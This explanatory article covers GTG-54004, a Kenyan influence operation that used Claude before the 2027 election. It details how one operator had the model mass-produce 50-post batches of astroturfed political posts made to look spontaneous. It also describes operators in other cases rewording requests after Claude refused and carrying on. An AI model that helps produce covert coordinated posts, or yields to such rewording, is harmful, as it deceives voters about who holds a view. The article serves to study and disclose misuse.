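# GTG-54004: the Kenyan influence operation that used Claude before the 2027 election

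## Kenya before the 2027 election, and how the operation came to light

GTG-54004 was a covert political campaign in Kenya that one unidentified person ran with the help of Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic described the campaign in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released on 10 September 2026. The operator had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 and told it to make them read like the remarks of ordinary citizens. Many of the posts praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy Cabinet Secretary (minister), for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the United Opposition, the coalition that hopes to unseat President William Ruto in 2027, was breaking apart, and attacked Rigathi Gachagua, a former deputy president, and Uhuru Kenyatta, a former president. Anthropic removed the account after a tip from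 OpenAI, a rival AI company, and judged that the posts had reached no real audience.

### The politicians and their parties

Two of the three politicians in the posts have changed sides since Kenya's last general election, in August 2022. Ruto narrowly won that election with Gachagua as his running mate. He led Kenya Kwanza, an alliance of his United Democratic Alliance and several smaller parties, and beat Raila Odinga, the veteran leader of the Orange Democratic Movement (ODM). Kenyatta, the outgoing president, had backed Odinga, although Ruto had been Kenyatta's deputy for nine years.

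Wandayi belonged to the losing side. He led the minority in the National Assembly as a member of ODM, which made him one of the government's main critics in parliament. In June 2024 young Kenyans protested against a bill that would have raised taxes, and some broke into the parliament building. Ruto dropped the bill, dismissed almost all his ministers in July and then gave several of the vacant posts to members of Odinga's party, with Wandayi receiving the energy ministry. Ruto called the new arrangement a "broad-based" government, and in March 2025 his party and ODM signed a cooperation agreement. Odinga died that October. Wandayi still held the energy ministry in September 2026, when the Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM covered the operation in *AI plot to divide opposition ahead of 2027 exposed* (2026).

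Anthropic thought the posts were plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but this history makes that term ambiguous. It can mean just Kenya Kwanza, the alliance that won in 2022, or it can also include the ODM politicians who joined the cabinet two years later, including the minister the operator praised.

Gachagua and Ruto fell out within two years of their victory, and in October 2024 the National Assembly impeached Gachagua. He denied the charges, but the Senate upheld several of them and removed him from office. Kithure Kindiki replaced him as deputy president. In 2025 Gachagua launched the Democracy for the Citizens Party, and by August 2026 he was presenting himself as the candidate best placed to beat Ruto, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), which republishes Capital FM's reporting.

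Kenyatta is a different sort of target because he cannot run for president again, having served the two terms the constitution allows, from 2013 to 2022. He matters as a possible backer of other candidates. His party, the Jubilee Party, has a presidential hopeful in Fred Matiang'i, his former interior minister. Kenyatta's current formal post in the party is less clear. In late September allAfrica called Matiang'i the Jubilee leader, but a story it carried in November called him only a presidential hopeful. The Kenyan technology site Techweez, in *Claude Used to Push Pro-Government Propaganda in Kenya* (2026), described both Kenyatta and Gachagua as increasingly critical of Ruto's government, which gives a pro-government campaign enough reason to target them together.

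The membership of the United Opposition is hard to establish because Anthropic used the term without listing members, and the groups that oppose Ruto kept regrouping under new names through 2026. On 24 August members of a "United Alternative Government" signed a memorandum promising to support a common presidential candidate. The next day, allAfrica reported, Gachagua met two other party leaders, Eugene Wamalwa of the Democratic Action Party of Kenya and Kalonzo Musyoka of the Wiper Party, whom opinion polls placed among the strongest contenders for the ticket. They said they wanted to avoid splitting the opposition vote among several candidates, as had happened in earlier elections.

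By October Musyoka was leading an alliance called Komboa Kenya. Wamalwa, speaking for the alliance, told a church congregation in Nairobi that it would open talks with Gachagua's camp and with Linda Mwananchi, a movement around the Nairobi senator Edwin Sifuna, allAfrica reported. Sifuna won his seat on an ODM ticket, so Wandayi's old party now has prominent figures on both sides of the contest. Matiang'i was holding rallies with Martha Karua of the People's Liberation Party, who had been Odinga's running mate in 2022, and with Ndindi Nyoro of the People's Party of Kenya. At a rally in Nakuru County, the three promised to unite behind a single candidate, according to allAfrica, but Karua would not yet say who. In mid-November Gachagua was still promising a deal by Christmas, allAfrica reported. "United Opposition" is best read as a name for this whole loose group, whose leaders want a single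 candidate but have not agreed on one.

Kenyans will vote for a president, parliament and county governments on Tuesday 10 August 2027. The Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission, which runs the country's elections, has published formal notice of the date, allAfrica reported on 14 September 2026. Capital FM had reported in August that the commission was keeping to the date despite a legal dispute over when the next presidential election is due. Njaaga's *IEBC sets August 10, 2027 as General Election date* gave the official campaign period as 29 May to 7 August.

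Since Anthropic's report covers activity the company stopped by August 2026, the Kenyan posts date from about nine months or more before that campaign opens. Opposition leaders were then deciding whether to stand together, so a claim that their coalition was collapsing had an obvious use.

### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The September 2026 edition covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and is 154 pages long, according to the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. The seven kinds of harm it covers are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, the development of conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one AI model on another's output to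 copy its abilities.

Nine of the cases are influence operations. Anthropic uses that term for efforts to manipulate public discussion by deceptive or covert means, usually while hiding who started, paid for or coordinated them.

| Anthropic's label | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-04001 | A Russian-speaking coordinator for Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group | Central African Republic |
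| GTG-54002 | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | United States, Brazil, France, Democratic Republic of Congo |
| GTG-84005 | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | Malaysia |
| GTG-24015 | Four people producing material for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience |
| GTG-34001 | People working in or for three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Iran and abroad |
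| GTG-54006 | One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh | Rural supporters of Bangladesh's Awami League |
| GTG-84006 | People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition movement MEK | Iranians at home and abroad |
| GTG-54004 | One unidentified person in Kenya | Kenya |
| GTG-84002 | One person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | United Nations bodies, European politicians and social media users |

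Anthropic connected seven of these cases to a named firm, movement, media outlet or state, but named no organisation behind the Bangladeshi and Kenyan operators. The Kenyan operation was also technically modest compared with the others. The French agency ran about 70 fake news sites, and the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and wrote software to produce false stories in fixed batches. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic described one account and a repeated request for 50 posts.

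The nine cases cannot show how common such campaigns are, in Kenya or elsewhere. Anthropic said it chose the most notable and novel activity it found and that the cases were not typical misuse. Selecting for novelty tends to leave out routine misuse, and a small domestic campaign of political posts may well be closer to routine than most of the other cases in the report.

Much of the international coverage focused on other chapters. Axios, in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), wrote about surveillance in Mali, China and Iran. The Next Web, in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, led with cyberattacks, spying, weapons software and biology. Kenyan outlets singled out the Kenyan case. Capital FM and Techweez both published stories about it on 11 September, the day after the release.

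### Three terms

GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's internal name for an actor it has seen abusing AI. Strictly, GTG-54004 refers to whoever was behind the account, but Anthropic puts the label at the head of each case, and it is now used for the operation too. The label does not identify the person or their employer.

Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. The word is a play on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because the "grassroots" support is fake. The deception is about where the opinion comes from, so a post praising a minister for something the minister really did can still be astroturf if a marketer wrote it and fifty supposed citizens published it.

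In 2018, Facebook popularised the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or why they post. The term gave Facebook grounds to remove networks of accounts without ruling on whether each post was true. Anthropic gives the example of someone who creates a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and uses them all to promote the same political view over a week.

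Anthropic applied both terms, astroturfing and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, to the Kenyan case. The operator showed an intention to astroturf by explicitly telling Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous commentary and not like a coordinated campaign. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires accounts that actually post together, so Anthropic had to look for evidence of it outside Claude.

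### What an AI company can see

When an operator uses Claude, the instructions and the finished text both pass through Anthropic's systems. Investigators there can examine the drafts, talking points and requests for changes, which readers of the published posts don't see. The operator then publishes the text through accounts on a social media site. Anthropic said, "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." From then on, the site has the useful records, which show which accounts posted, when, and how many people viewed the posts.

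Social media companies can see fifty accounts make similar points on the same afternoon, but they have to infer from timing, wording and technical traces whether one person is behind them. An AI company may find that person at work, sometimes before anything has been published, which is why Anthropic says it can often stop an operation early. But it knows much less about what happens after publication.

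Anthropic relies on open-source research, data from other companies and published reporting to follow material after it leaves Claude. In the Russian state-media case, its investigators found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly, and a Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views. For Kenya, Anthropic published an image of accounts promoting Wandayi and described them as coordinated clusters of inauthentic accounts. It did not report a word-for-word match, the dates of the operator's sessions or the total number of posts.

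The Kenyan passage is about a page long, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Anthropic could read the batches of 50, the hashtags and the instruction to sound spontaneous directly in the account's activity, so there is little reason to doubt them. It inferred from the content and the investigators' other findings that the campaign was entirely Kenyan and favoured the governing side on purpose, and it worded those claims more cautiously.

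Outsiders have had little chance to test either kind of claim. In the Central African case, an investigative group called All Eyes on Wagner supplied the first lead and independently confirmed who was involved, but no independent investigation of the Kenyan operation is known. Capital FM and Techweez ran stories on 11 September, but they took their account of how the operation worked from Anthropic, so the stories do not independently confirm that account.

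## What the posts said about the electricity tariff and the opposition

The operator's posts praised Wandayi over electricity prices and claimed that the United Opposition was breaking apart. Anthropic found that a large portion of the posts praised Wandayi, using the hashtags #PowerReliefKE and #PoweringTheNewKenya. Anthropic summarised the posts in its written account but did not quote any, so any comparison with real events has to rely on that summary.

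Wandayi told the press on 3 June 2026 that the application for higher prices was off, and Anthropic's report covers only misuse that the company stopped by August. The operator therefore almost certainly produced the praise in those three months. No similar evidence dates the posts about the opposition.

### Kenya Power's application

Kenya Power is the state-controlled company that sells nearly all of the country's electricity. The Energy and Petroleum Regulatory Authority (EPRA) must approve its prices and sets a base tariff, the basic price of a kilowatt-hour (kWh), for three years at a time. Bills also include charges that change more often. Every month, EPRA resets the charges for power-station fuel and the shilling's exchange rate, as well as a small levy for water management.

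The base tariff in force in early 2026 dated from April 2023. It rose in its first year and fell in the next two. *Homes brace for new power tariffs in July*, a Nation Media Group story in Mwanaspoti, put the price of 200 kWh at Sh5,656.88 around the time of the new application, about 11 per cent less than in April 2023. With lower prices, Kenya Power's revenue fell by Sh11.84 billion in the year to June 2025 even though it sold more electricity. The company wanted more money for several projects, above all an upgrade of the overloaded network that many people blamed for blackouts.

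On 31 March 2026 Kenya Power asked the regulator, EPRA, to approve a new base tariff for 1 July 2026 to June 2029. The law requires public consultation before EPRA can decide. EPRA planned to open its hearings on 25 May, but its *Postponement of Public Consultative Forums on the Proposed Electricity Retail Tariff Application* (2026) moved them to 15–24 June, in seven towns and cities from Kisumu to Mombasa.

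Energy costs were already a political problem by then. Conflict in the Middle East had pushed up the price of oil, and Kenya imports all its refined fuel. The Star (2026) reported that steep fuel price increases in May led to a nationwide transport strike, and Ruto responded by cutting the price of diesel. According to Dawan Africa (2026), the electricity tariff application had worried consumers, manufacturers and business groups before any hearing took place. Households were struggling with food and fuel prices, and businesses warned that more expensive electricity would raise the price of basic goods.

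Wandayi made his announcement nine days after the postponement. No hearing took place, and EPRA never ruled on the application. Anthropic described the price rise as "scheduled", which is a little too strong, since 1 July was only the date Kenya Power had asked for.

### The size of the proposed rise

It is uncertain how much more Kenya Power wanted to charge. Mwanaspoti reported, before the withdrawal, that the proposed prices were still undisclosed. The French Treasury's *Renewable Energies & Sustainable City Club* (2026), a newsletter from the French embassy in Nairobi, gives the only precise estimate. It puts the increases at 14 to 31.8 per cent, with the price for ordinary households rising from Sh16.45 to Sh21.68 per kWh. It also describes a plan to lower the limit for a subsidised "lifeline" price from 100 kWh a month to 30.

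Those figures probably belong to an older application. The business site Khusoko reported that Kenya Power asked for exactly Sh21.68 in October 2022, and Capital Business' *Cost of power per unit to go up* (2023) described the same change to the lifeline limit. EPRA then lowered the limit to 30 kWh in April 2023, according to Mwanaspoti, so Kenya Power had no reason to request that again three years later. The 31.8 per cent is the increase from Sh16.45 to Sh21.68, so it isn't separate evidence. Kenya Power wanted a higher base tariff in 2026, but the size of the increase it sought is not reliably known.

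### Who stopped the rise

Accounts of the withdrawal agree on the date but credit different people. In the Ministry of Energy and Petroleum's *Press Statement on Retail Electricity Tariff Review* (2026), Wandayi attributed the withdrawal to consultations within government and with "key sector stakeholders". He thanked consumers, industry and the public for their views and did not present the decision as his alone. On its website, the ministry credited "the Government" in *Ministry of Energy Withdraws Proposed Retail Electricity Tariff* (2026).

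The Nairobi newspaper The Standard reported more bluntly that the government had "yielded to public pressure" and directed Kenya Power, which the state controls, to withdraw its request to raise electricity prices (*Kenya Power shelves bid to hike electricity cost after uproar*, 2026). On this account, ministers who had just faced a strike over fuel gave way after households and businesses objected.

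The posts credited Wandayi with protecting consumers from Kenya Power, although the company belongs to the sector he oversees. They left out the people who had objected. If The Standard was right, those people had won the concession that the operator's invented citizens thanked the minister for.

The praise still had a factual basis. Wandayi runs the ministry, announced the decision, and presumably had a large say in it. Some ordinary news coverage gave him the same credit. *Relief for consumers as electricity bills remain unchanged* (Lawi, 2026), a story for The Star, had a headline that described Wandayi as withdrawing the application himself. The headline also used the word "relief", which the operator put in a hashtag. A reader who saw one of the posts in June would have had little reason to find its content strange.

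Praise for the freeze also tends to leave out its cost. The Standard warned that holding prices down could strain Kenya Power, whose profit after tax had already fallen from Sh30 billion to Sh24.46 billion in a year. When reporters asked about this, Wandayi said the government was convinced the current tariff was sustainable. He gave no figures in the reply The Standard printed.

### Bills after the freeze

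The withdrawal froze only the base tariff. The monthly charges kept changing afterwards, as shown by reports for June (Eastleigh Voice, *Kenyans to pay more for electricity after EPRA introduces new tariff adjustments*, 2026), August (Kamau, *EPRA Raises Electricity Costs by KSh4.70 per Unit in August*, 2026) and October (allAfrica, *Consumers to Pay More for Electricity As EPRA Announces New October Charges*, 2026).

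| Charge per kWh | June 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Sh3.14 | Sh3.51 | Sh3.22 |
| Exchange rate | Sh0.72 | Sh1.18 | Sh0.87 |
| Water levy | Sh0.014 | Sh0.015 | Sh0.013 |
| Total | Sh3.87 | Sh4.70 | Sh4.10 |

Between June and August these charges rose by about Sh0.83 per kWh. A household that used 50 kWh a month would have paid roughly Sh42 more, before tax, while the posts were celebrating relief. That doesn't make their praise of the minister for stopping a price rise false, because a higher base tariff would have increased bills further.

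News outlets framed the June charges in opposite ways. allAfrica's *Electricity Costs Fall By Sh0.27 Per kWh in June* (2026) reported Wandayi's 10 June announcement that electricity costs had fallen by Sh0.27 per kWh that month, helped by cheaper fuel, a smaller exchange-rate charge and more hydropower. Eastleigh Voice told readers that they would pay more, because the monthly charges add Sh3.87 to the base price of each unit. Wandayi was comparing June with the month before, while the Eastleigh Voice headline makes sense only as a comparison with a bill without monthly charges.

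Other coverage made the freeze sound firmer than it was. Kamau (2026), in *No Electricity Price Increase as Kenya Power Drops Tariff Review Plan*, wrote that prices would stay unchanged through 2029. Wandayi had said only that the current tariff would remain "unless otherwise lawfully reviewed", and EPRA's *Cancellation of Public Consultative Forums* (2026) contains the same condition. Kenya Power can therefore apply again for a tariff review, including after the election.

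### The claim that the opposition was collapsing

Capital FM described the second message as portraying the United Opposition as "fractured". This message is harder to compare with events because Anthropic gave neither dates nor wording for it, so it is unclear whether the operator exploited a particular quarrel or just repeated that the coalition was finished.

The opposition had a serious dispute over who should run against Ruto, which the operation could exploit. Gachagua, Musyoka and Matiang'i all hoped for the nomination, and each could argue for a single opposition candidate while expecting the others to step aside.

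Gachagua and Kenyatta were an obvious pair to target. They had been on opposite sides in 2022, and both come from the Mount Kenya region, which voted heavily for Ruto that year and which any opposition candidate now wants to win. Gachagua's party and Jubilee were promoting different men for president, so voters could easily believe that the two camps were falling out.

But a contest for the nomination is much less serious than a collapse. The pledge and the meeting of late August show that opposition leaders still thought an alliance was worth having at the end of the period in which the operator could have been active. They are weaker evidence of how the leaders were getting on in June or July.

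Later events partly supported the operator's version, since the opposition leaders were working in separate groups by October. But those groups were still negotiating over a common candidate in November, so the posts exaggerated by presenting the situation as a break-up.

Kenyan voters have good reason to take such a claim seriously. In 1992 President Daniel arap Moi won re-election with just over 36 per cent of the vote because his opponents split the rest. Ten years later most of the opposition united behind Mwai Kibaki, who easily beat the ruling party's candidate, Kenyatta. Supporters who believe the coalition has already failed may see less point in voting for it, and party leaders may be less willing to make concessions to save it.

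Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, exposed fabricated items about the opposition in August and September 2026. No known evidence connects those items to this operator, and Anthropic did not report that the operator forged documents, images or quotations.

### Why selective framing is hard to fact-check

A fabricated item gives a fact-checker a specific claim to test. If a picture shows a newspaper front page announcing that two leaders have split, the fact-checker can look up the real front page or call the editor. If a post attributes a quotation to Gachagua, the fact-checker can look for the speech, interview or statement it came from. If there isn't one, the fact-checker can publish a short verdict that readers will understand.

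The tariff episode contains a few claims of that kind. Anyone can compare "prices are frozen until 2029" with the ministry's statement and see that the claim goes too far. A post saying that Wandayi had saved households from a 31.8 per cent increase would conflict with the 2022 application. Anthropic did not report that the operator's posts made either claim.

The claim "Wandayi stopped the price rise" is much harder to rule on. Kenya Power did apply, the application did end, and Wandayi did announce that it had ended. It is unclear how much of this was his doing and how much was due to the public, business or colleagues worried about another strike. The people who know were in private meetings. The Standard's account is plausible and fits the timing, but it doesn't show that Wandayi played no important part. A careful fact-checker could say only that the post leaves out important context,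 and many fact-checkers have a label for that. This verdict is weaker than "fake", and a supporter of the minister can easily dismiss it as a difference of opinion.

Another problem with the claim about the opposition is that "breaking apart" has no agreed threshold. One reader might apply it after a single cancelled meeting, and another only after two rival candidates had registered. The claim is also partly a prediction. A fact-checker in July 2026 could have shown that the leaders were still talking, but not that they would still be together in August 2027.

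Someone checking the posts one at a time would also have missed the astroturfing. Many real Kenyans were presumably pleased that the price rise would not go ahead, and many doubted that the opposition would hold together, so a sincere post could have read almost the same as one of the operator's.

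## How talking points became batches of 50 posts

According to Anthropic, the operator gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into exactly 50 short posts. The operator repeated this in several separate conversations. Anthropic described the requests in outline but did not publish their exact wording.

### From talking points to finished posts

The operator alone first picked the electricity tariff as a subject, decided that Wandayi deserved the credit, and chose Gachagua and Kenyatta as targets. Some others in Anthropic's report used Claude for this kind of planning too. Those working for Iranian propaganda institutions, for instance, had it write campaign plans and doctrine manuals. Anthropic reported nothing similar from Kenya, where the operator used Claude to write, edit and format posts.

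The operator also supplied the hashtags, so Claude only had to fit them into the posts. The two in the tariff posts total 34 characters, about an eighth of the space in a standard post on X. When many accounts use the same new hashtag within a few hours, the subject can look popular.

The operator then told Claude to make the posts look spontaneous. The operator wanted to deceive readers, and Claude helped by varying the wording. If 50 accounts publish the same sentence, a reader who sees three of them will notice, and a social media company can find the rest with a simple text search. Posts that make the same point in different words are harder to connect.

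It is unclear how varied the posts were. Anthropic said the campaign pushed "identical, unified messages" about the tariff "across different conversations". The conversations could be the operator's sessions with Claude or discussions on social media, and "identical" could refer to the wording or just to the argument.

Claude also fitted the posts to a length limit. Anthropic called them "character-counted" and said they were formatted for publishing across platforms, although it found the campaign on only one. X's developer documentation gives a limit of 280 characters, with a link counting as 23 characters whatever its length and an emoji counting as two. A correct count saves someone from having to shorten posts that run over. Language models can miscount characters because they process text in larger fragments, and Anthropic did not say whether the operator had to correct any posts.

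In several sessions, Claude put the batch in a small interactive panel with a function for copying all 50 posts at once. Capital FM's story, republished by allAfrica, said this allowed messages to be "copied and published at once", but Anthropic described only the copying. Each post has to be published separately, so a block of 50 is most useful to someone about to pass it on, perhaps to a scheduling tool, a spreadsheet or whoever ran the accounts. Anthropic did not say where the operator pasted the text.

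Anthropic said that instead of talking points, the operator frequently brought batches of 50 topics and tweets already in draft, and had Claude refine them and make them sound more human. Anthropic did not say whether the drafts came from the operator, a colleague, a client or another AI model.

### How much of the message came from Claude

Anthropic concluded that Claude's main value to the operator was volume and the appearance of authenticity. It also said the people behind the campaign had "completely decided" its core messages before using Claude. Anthropic based both judgments on requests that its investigators could read.

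The word "core" leaves room for Claude to have added details, though, since turning one talking point into 50 posts takes some invention. One post might seem to come from a shopkeeper with a fridge to run, another from a parent who had been dreading the next bill. Such details don't change the politics, but they make a post read like one person's opinion. Claude probably made up most of them if the operator gave it only a few talking points, but it may have added very few if the operator brought 50 finished drafts. Anthropic did not say how often each happened.

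The Kenyan posts needed to sound as if they had different authors, but as far as is known they were all meant for the same general audience. Anthropic did not report that the operator adapted them to particular groups of readers. The operation in Malaysia, by contrast, used census and electoral data to target voters in each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies.

### The cost of one batch

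Anthropic did not say how many posts, sessions or social media accounts there were, so nobody outside the company can work out what the campaign cost. The price of a single batch is easier to estimate. The calculation here is an illustration and does not use the operator's bills.

At X's standard limit of 280 characters per post, a batch of 50 posts could hold at most 14,000 characters. AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, which can be a whole word or part of one. A token is roughly 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, so the batch comes to about 4,000 tokens. Some newer models split the same text into more tokens. Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, uses about 30 per cent more than Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, which raises the batch to about 5,200 tokens.

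In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Sonnet 5.5 at $10 per million output tokens. At that price, 50 posts would cost about 5.2 cents, and 5,000 would cost about $5.20.

The operator may well have used an older model. Anthropic said only that the cases it described involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, three lines of Claude models. In June 2026, around the time of the tariff posts, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Sonnet 4.6 at $15 per million output tokens and the smaller Haiku 4.5 at $5. A batch of 4,000 output tokens would have cost 6 cents with Sonnet and 2 cents with Haiku.

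Other charges would add little. Giving Sonnet 5.5 a full batch of drafts to rewrite would add about one cent, because input costs less than output. Sonnet 5.5 also generates reasoning before it answers, which Anthropic bills as output, and the code for a copy-all panel would use more tokens still. If all this tripled the output, the batch would cost about 16 cents. Posts in Swahili, or in a mix of Swahili and English, would have a different token count. Someone using the Claude app would not pay per batch, since the app is available free or for a monthly fee.

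With costs this low, the time Claude saved mattered more than the money. A person who spent two minutes on each post would need an hour and 40 minutes to write 50, and would probably start repeating phrases long before the end. Claude can produce a batch in a few minutes at most. Publishing the posts was still separate work, and Anthropic described no software that did it for the operator.

### A campaign run by hand

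The Bangladeshi operation in the same report was also the work of one person, but that person had automated most of it.

| | Kenya | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| How requests reached Claude | The operator made them in separate sessions | A custom program connected directly to Claude |
| Contents of a batch | 50 posts | 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 prompts for an image generator |
| Claude accounts | 1 | 29 |
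| After the text was written | A copy-all function in several sessions | Cloud folders, then conversion to audio and video |
| Publication | Method not reported | A script scheduled videos on YouTube a month or more ahead |
| Known output | Not reported | At least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts |

The Bangladeshi totals correspond to at least 100 complete batches. Once the program existed, its owner did not need to write a new request for each batch. In Kenya, as far as Anthropic's account shows, someone had to open a session, enter the material and copy out the finished posts each time. The copy-all function is consistent with this, because a program would not need it. By contrast, LKM Company, the French agency with the fake news sites, had Claude return articles in a fixed, machine-readable format, which let it publish them automatically.

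Anthropic also noted that influence operations increasingly keep their instructions in files that an AI model can reuse across sessions. The Kenyan operator had a simpler version, a template also used to advertise shops. Anthropic did not mention any stored memory or custom software in this case.

Working by hand limited how much the operator could produce, but a campaign of short posts may not have needed more. Working this way may also have drawn less attention, because a person who asks for a few batches of tweets looks much like any other customer. The Bangladeshi operator, by contrast, rotated accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection.

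### Why such requests are hard to refuse

Anthropic did not mention Claude refusing any of the Kenyan operator's requests. It could have left a refusal out, but the operator clearly obtained batches of posts in several sessions.

Anthropic's rules already prohibited this use. *An update on our election safeguards*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, listed deceptive political campaigns among the prohibited uses of Claude. By late November, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* was more specific, naming astroturfing and banning the use of fake accounts to mislead people about how widely a view is held.

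Anthropic does allow ordinary political writing. The technology site Neowin reported that the company had replaced its blanket bans on political content with narrower restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses. The change was part of a policy update that took effect on 15 September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). A candidate's press officer can therefore ask Claude for slogans, and a supporter can ask for help with a post thanking a minister.

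Most of what the Kenyan operator asked for is normal in a request for social media posts. Copywriters work to character limits, include hashtags and try to sound informal. They also ask for many versions of the same message, since they may want to pick the best three out of 50. A model that refused every request with these features would also refuse shops, charities and honest campaigners.

The operator asked that the posts not look like a coordinated campaign, although they were one. Unlike a request for a conversational tone, this was a request to mislead readers about where the posts came from. A party that publishes under its own name has no need to hide its coordination. In the sessions that contained this instruction, Claude had sufficient grounds to refuse. The sessions in which the operator only wanted drafts polished may have contained no such sign, and someone would have had to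 compare several of them to notice the pattern.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that its models handle isolated requests better than longer exchanges. For the April update, Anthropic tried 600 election-related prompts on two models. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time. In longer simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, the rates fell to 94 per cent for Opus and 90 per cent for Sonnet.

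The longer conversations are probably the better guide to a case like this one, but Anthropic did not publish them, and it is not known whether the operator used either model. Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions when it releases a model, which should reduce the risk somewhat. But an operator can try again after a refusal, so some requests can still succeed even if the failure rate is low.

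Another of Anthropic's tests measured whether models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. The Kenyan operator did not need to make such an obvious request. People had already decided on the message and Claude did not publish the posts, so the requests to Claude were mainly for writing, the part of a campaign that most resembles legitimate work.

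The refusals that Anthropic did report involved more visible harm than a post thanking Wandayi for stable electricity prices, which names no victim and contains no alarming phrase. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a fabricated dossier as material for political defamation and resisted language that openly suggested a psychological operation. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused an operator who wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

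Both operators continued after the refusals. The Malaysian operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the same capability, while the Central African one attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The latter also used Claude to score the radio station's staff, partly on their politics. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept going.

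Refusing the Kenyan operator might have had a similar result. The operator could have dropped the instruction about hiding the campaign and asked for the same posts without it. Claude would have had less reason to refuse the next batch, and Anthropic's investigators would have lost their clearest evidence of what the operator intended.

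## The marketing business behind the account, and who may have ordered the posts

Anthropic found that the operator also used the same workflow with Claude to produce posts for Kenyan retail brands, under the marketing persona "SHANKI"/"Elkins Marketer". Anthropic did not name the brands or say whether the two names belong to one person or to a person and a business.

The shop posts and the political posts used the same template, word for word. One retail job began with a promotional broadcast, which may have been a message the shop had already sent to its customers, since WhatsApp calls a message to many contacts at once a "broadcast". The operator rewrote it as tweets that looked like ordinary people's remarks, with a link in every fifth one. Anthropic did not say whether the political posts contained links.

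The retail work is the best clue to what kind of person the operator was, because someone who advertises shops under a trade name is probably in business. Anthropic seems to have thought so too. It said that in two of its influence cases, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside ordinary commercial work. One was clearly LKM Company, the French agency. Anthropic did not name the other, but Kenya is the only other case in which it described advertising for ordinary businesses. The firm could still be one person working alone.

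### How a paid campaign works in Kenya

Anthropic said the case fitted a common pattern in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to manipulate narratives. Two Mozilla Foundation fellows, the Nairobi journalist and data scientist Odanga Madung and the cybersecurity analyst Brian Obilo, described this trade in detail in September 2021. They collected tweets with monitoring software, tracked which hashtags reached Twitter's trending list and interviewed influencers who had taken part.

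Mozilla Foundation's *Inside the shadowy world of disinformation for hire in Kenya* reported at least 11 campaigns over two months of research, with more than 23,000 tweets from 3,700 accounts. Hack Liberty's entry of the same title in an online catalogue of influence operations includes extracts from the full study, which give the same totals for tweets and accounts but mention nine campaigns and three months. Many of the tweets attacked judges and activists who opposed the Building Bridges Initiative, a plan, supported by Odinga and then-President Kenyatta, to amend the constitution.

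Global Voices' *How to use social media to win an election* (2023) reported interviews with three influencers who said Ruto's party had hired them for the 2022 election. One of them, a 27-year-old the article calls James, owned a marketing agency and recruited smaller influencers through WhatsApp groups. Other teams worked more openly. *Election influencers for hire* (2022), an AFP story in Malaysia's The Star, described a 23-year-old influencer who worked for a political party from an office in Thika, north of Nairobi.

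Influencers interviewed by Madung and Obilo said that organisers added them to a WhatsApp group and told them what to post, which hashtags to use, which tweets to engage with and whom to target. The organisers were anonymous and often supplied the content. Influencers may therefore know little about the client, and those who know more may not say so. The BBC's *Kenyan influencers paid to take 'guerrilla warfare' online* reported that the interviewees refused to reveal who paid them. VICE's *Verified Twitter users in Kenya are being paid to spread disinformation* reported that the researchers did not know where the money came from.

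The operator's work resembles the organiser's part of this process. The operator could paste a block of 50 finished posts, which Claude had made easy to copy, straight into a WhatsApp group. Anthropic said the campaign stayed among fake accounts and "local influences", presumably meaning influencers, so some of the people who posted may have been real Kenyans paid to do so. It did not report finding any such group or payments.

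### Getting a hashtag to trend

Influencers and their clients judge a campaign mainly by whether its hashtag reaches the trending list, where people who follow none of the accounts can see it. Eight of the 11 campaigns on Mozilla Foundation's list reached it. One interviewee said that owners of verified accounts rented them out to help hashtags trend, in return for a share of the money. Madung and Obilo contacted the owners of the verified accounts they had identified, and all denied it.

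The Kenyan blogger Cyprian Nyakundi, quoted by Global Voices, said about 20 accounts had once been enough to make a hashtag trend in two hours, but it now took more than 30 accounts and over 1,600 posts. The posts also had to be unique and come from different places and internet addresses, or Twitter might treat the accounts as bots.

By Nyakundi's figures, each account would post about 53 times in two hours. The operator's batches of exactly 50 could therefore each supply roughly one account for a single push, and a whole push would take about 32 batches. Anthropic gave no reason for the batch size, though, and 50 may just be a round number.

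Amnesty International's *This fear, everyone is feeling it* (2025) includes a more recent insider account, from a June 2025 interview with a man Amnesty calls John. He runs covert campaigns on X for political and commercial clients, including government figures. He said he belonged to a WhatsApp network of about 20 people and knew of five such networks. A government contact decided the key messages, and the network turned them into posts with hashtags and images, often using AI for the images.

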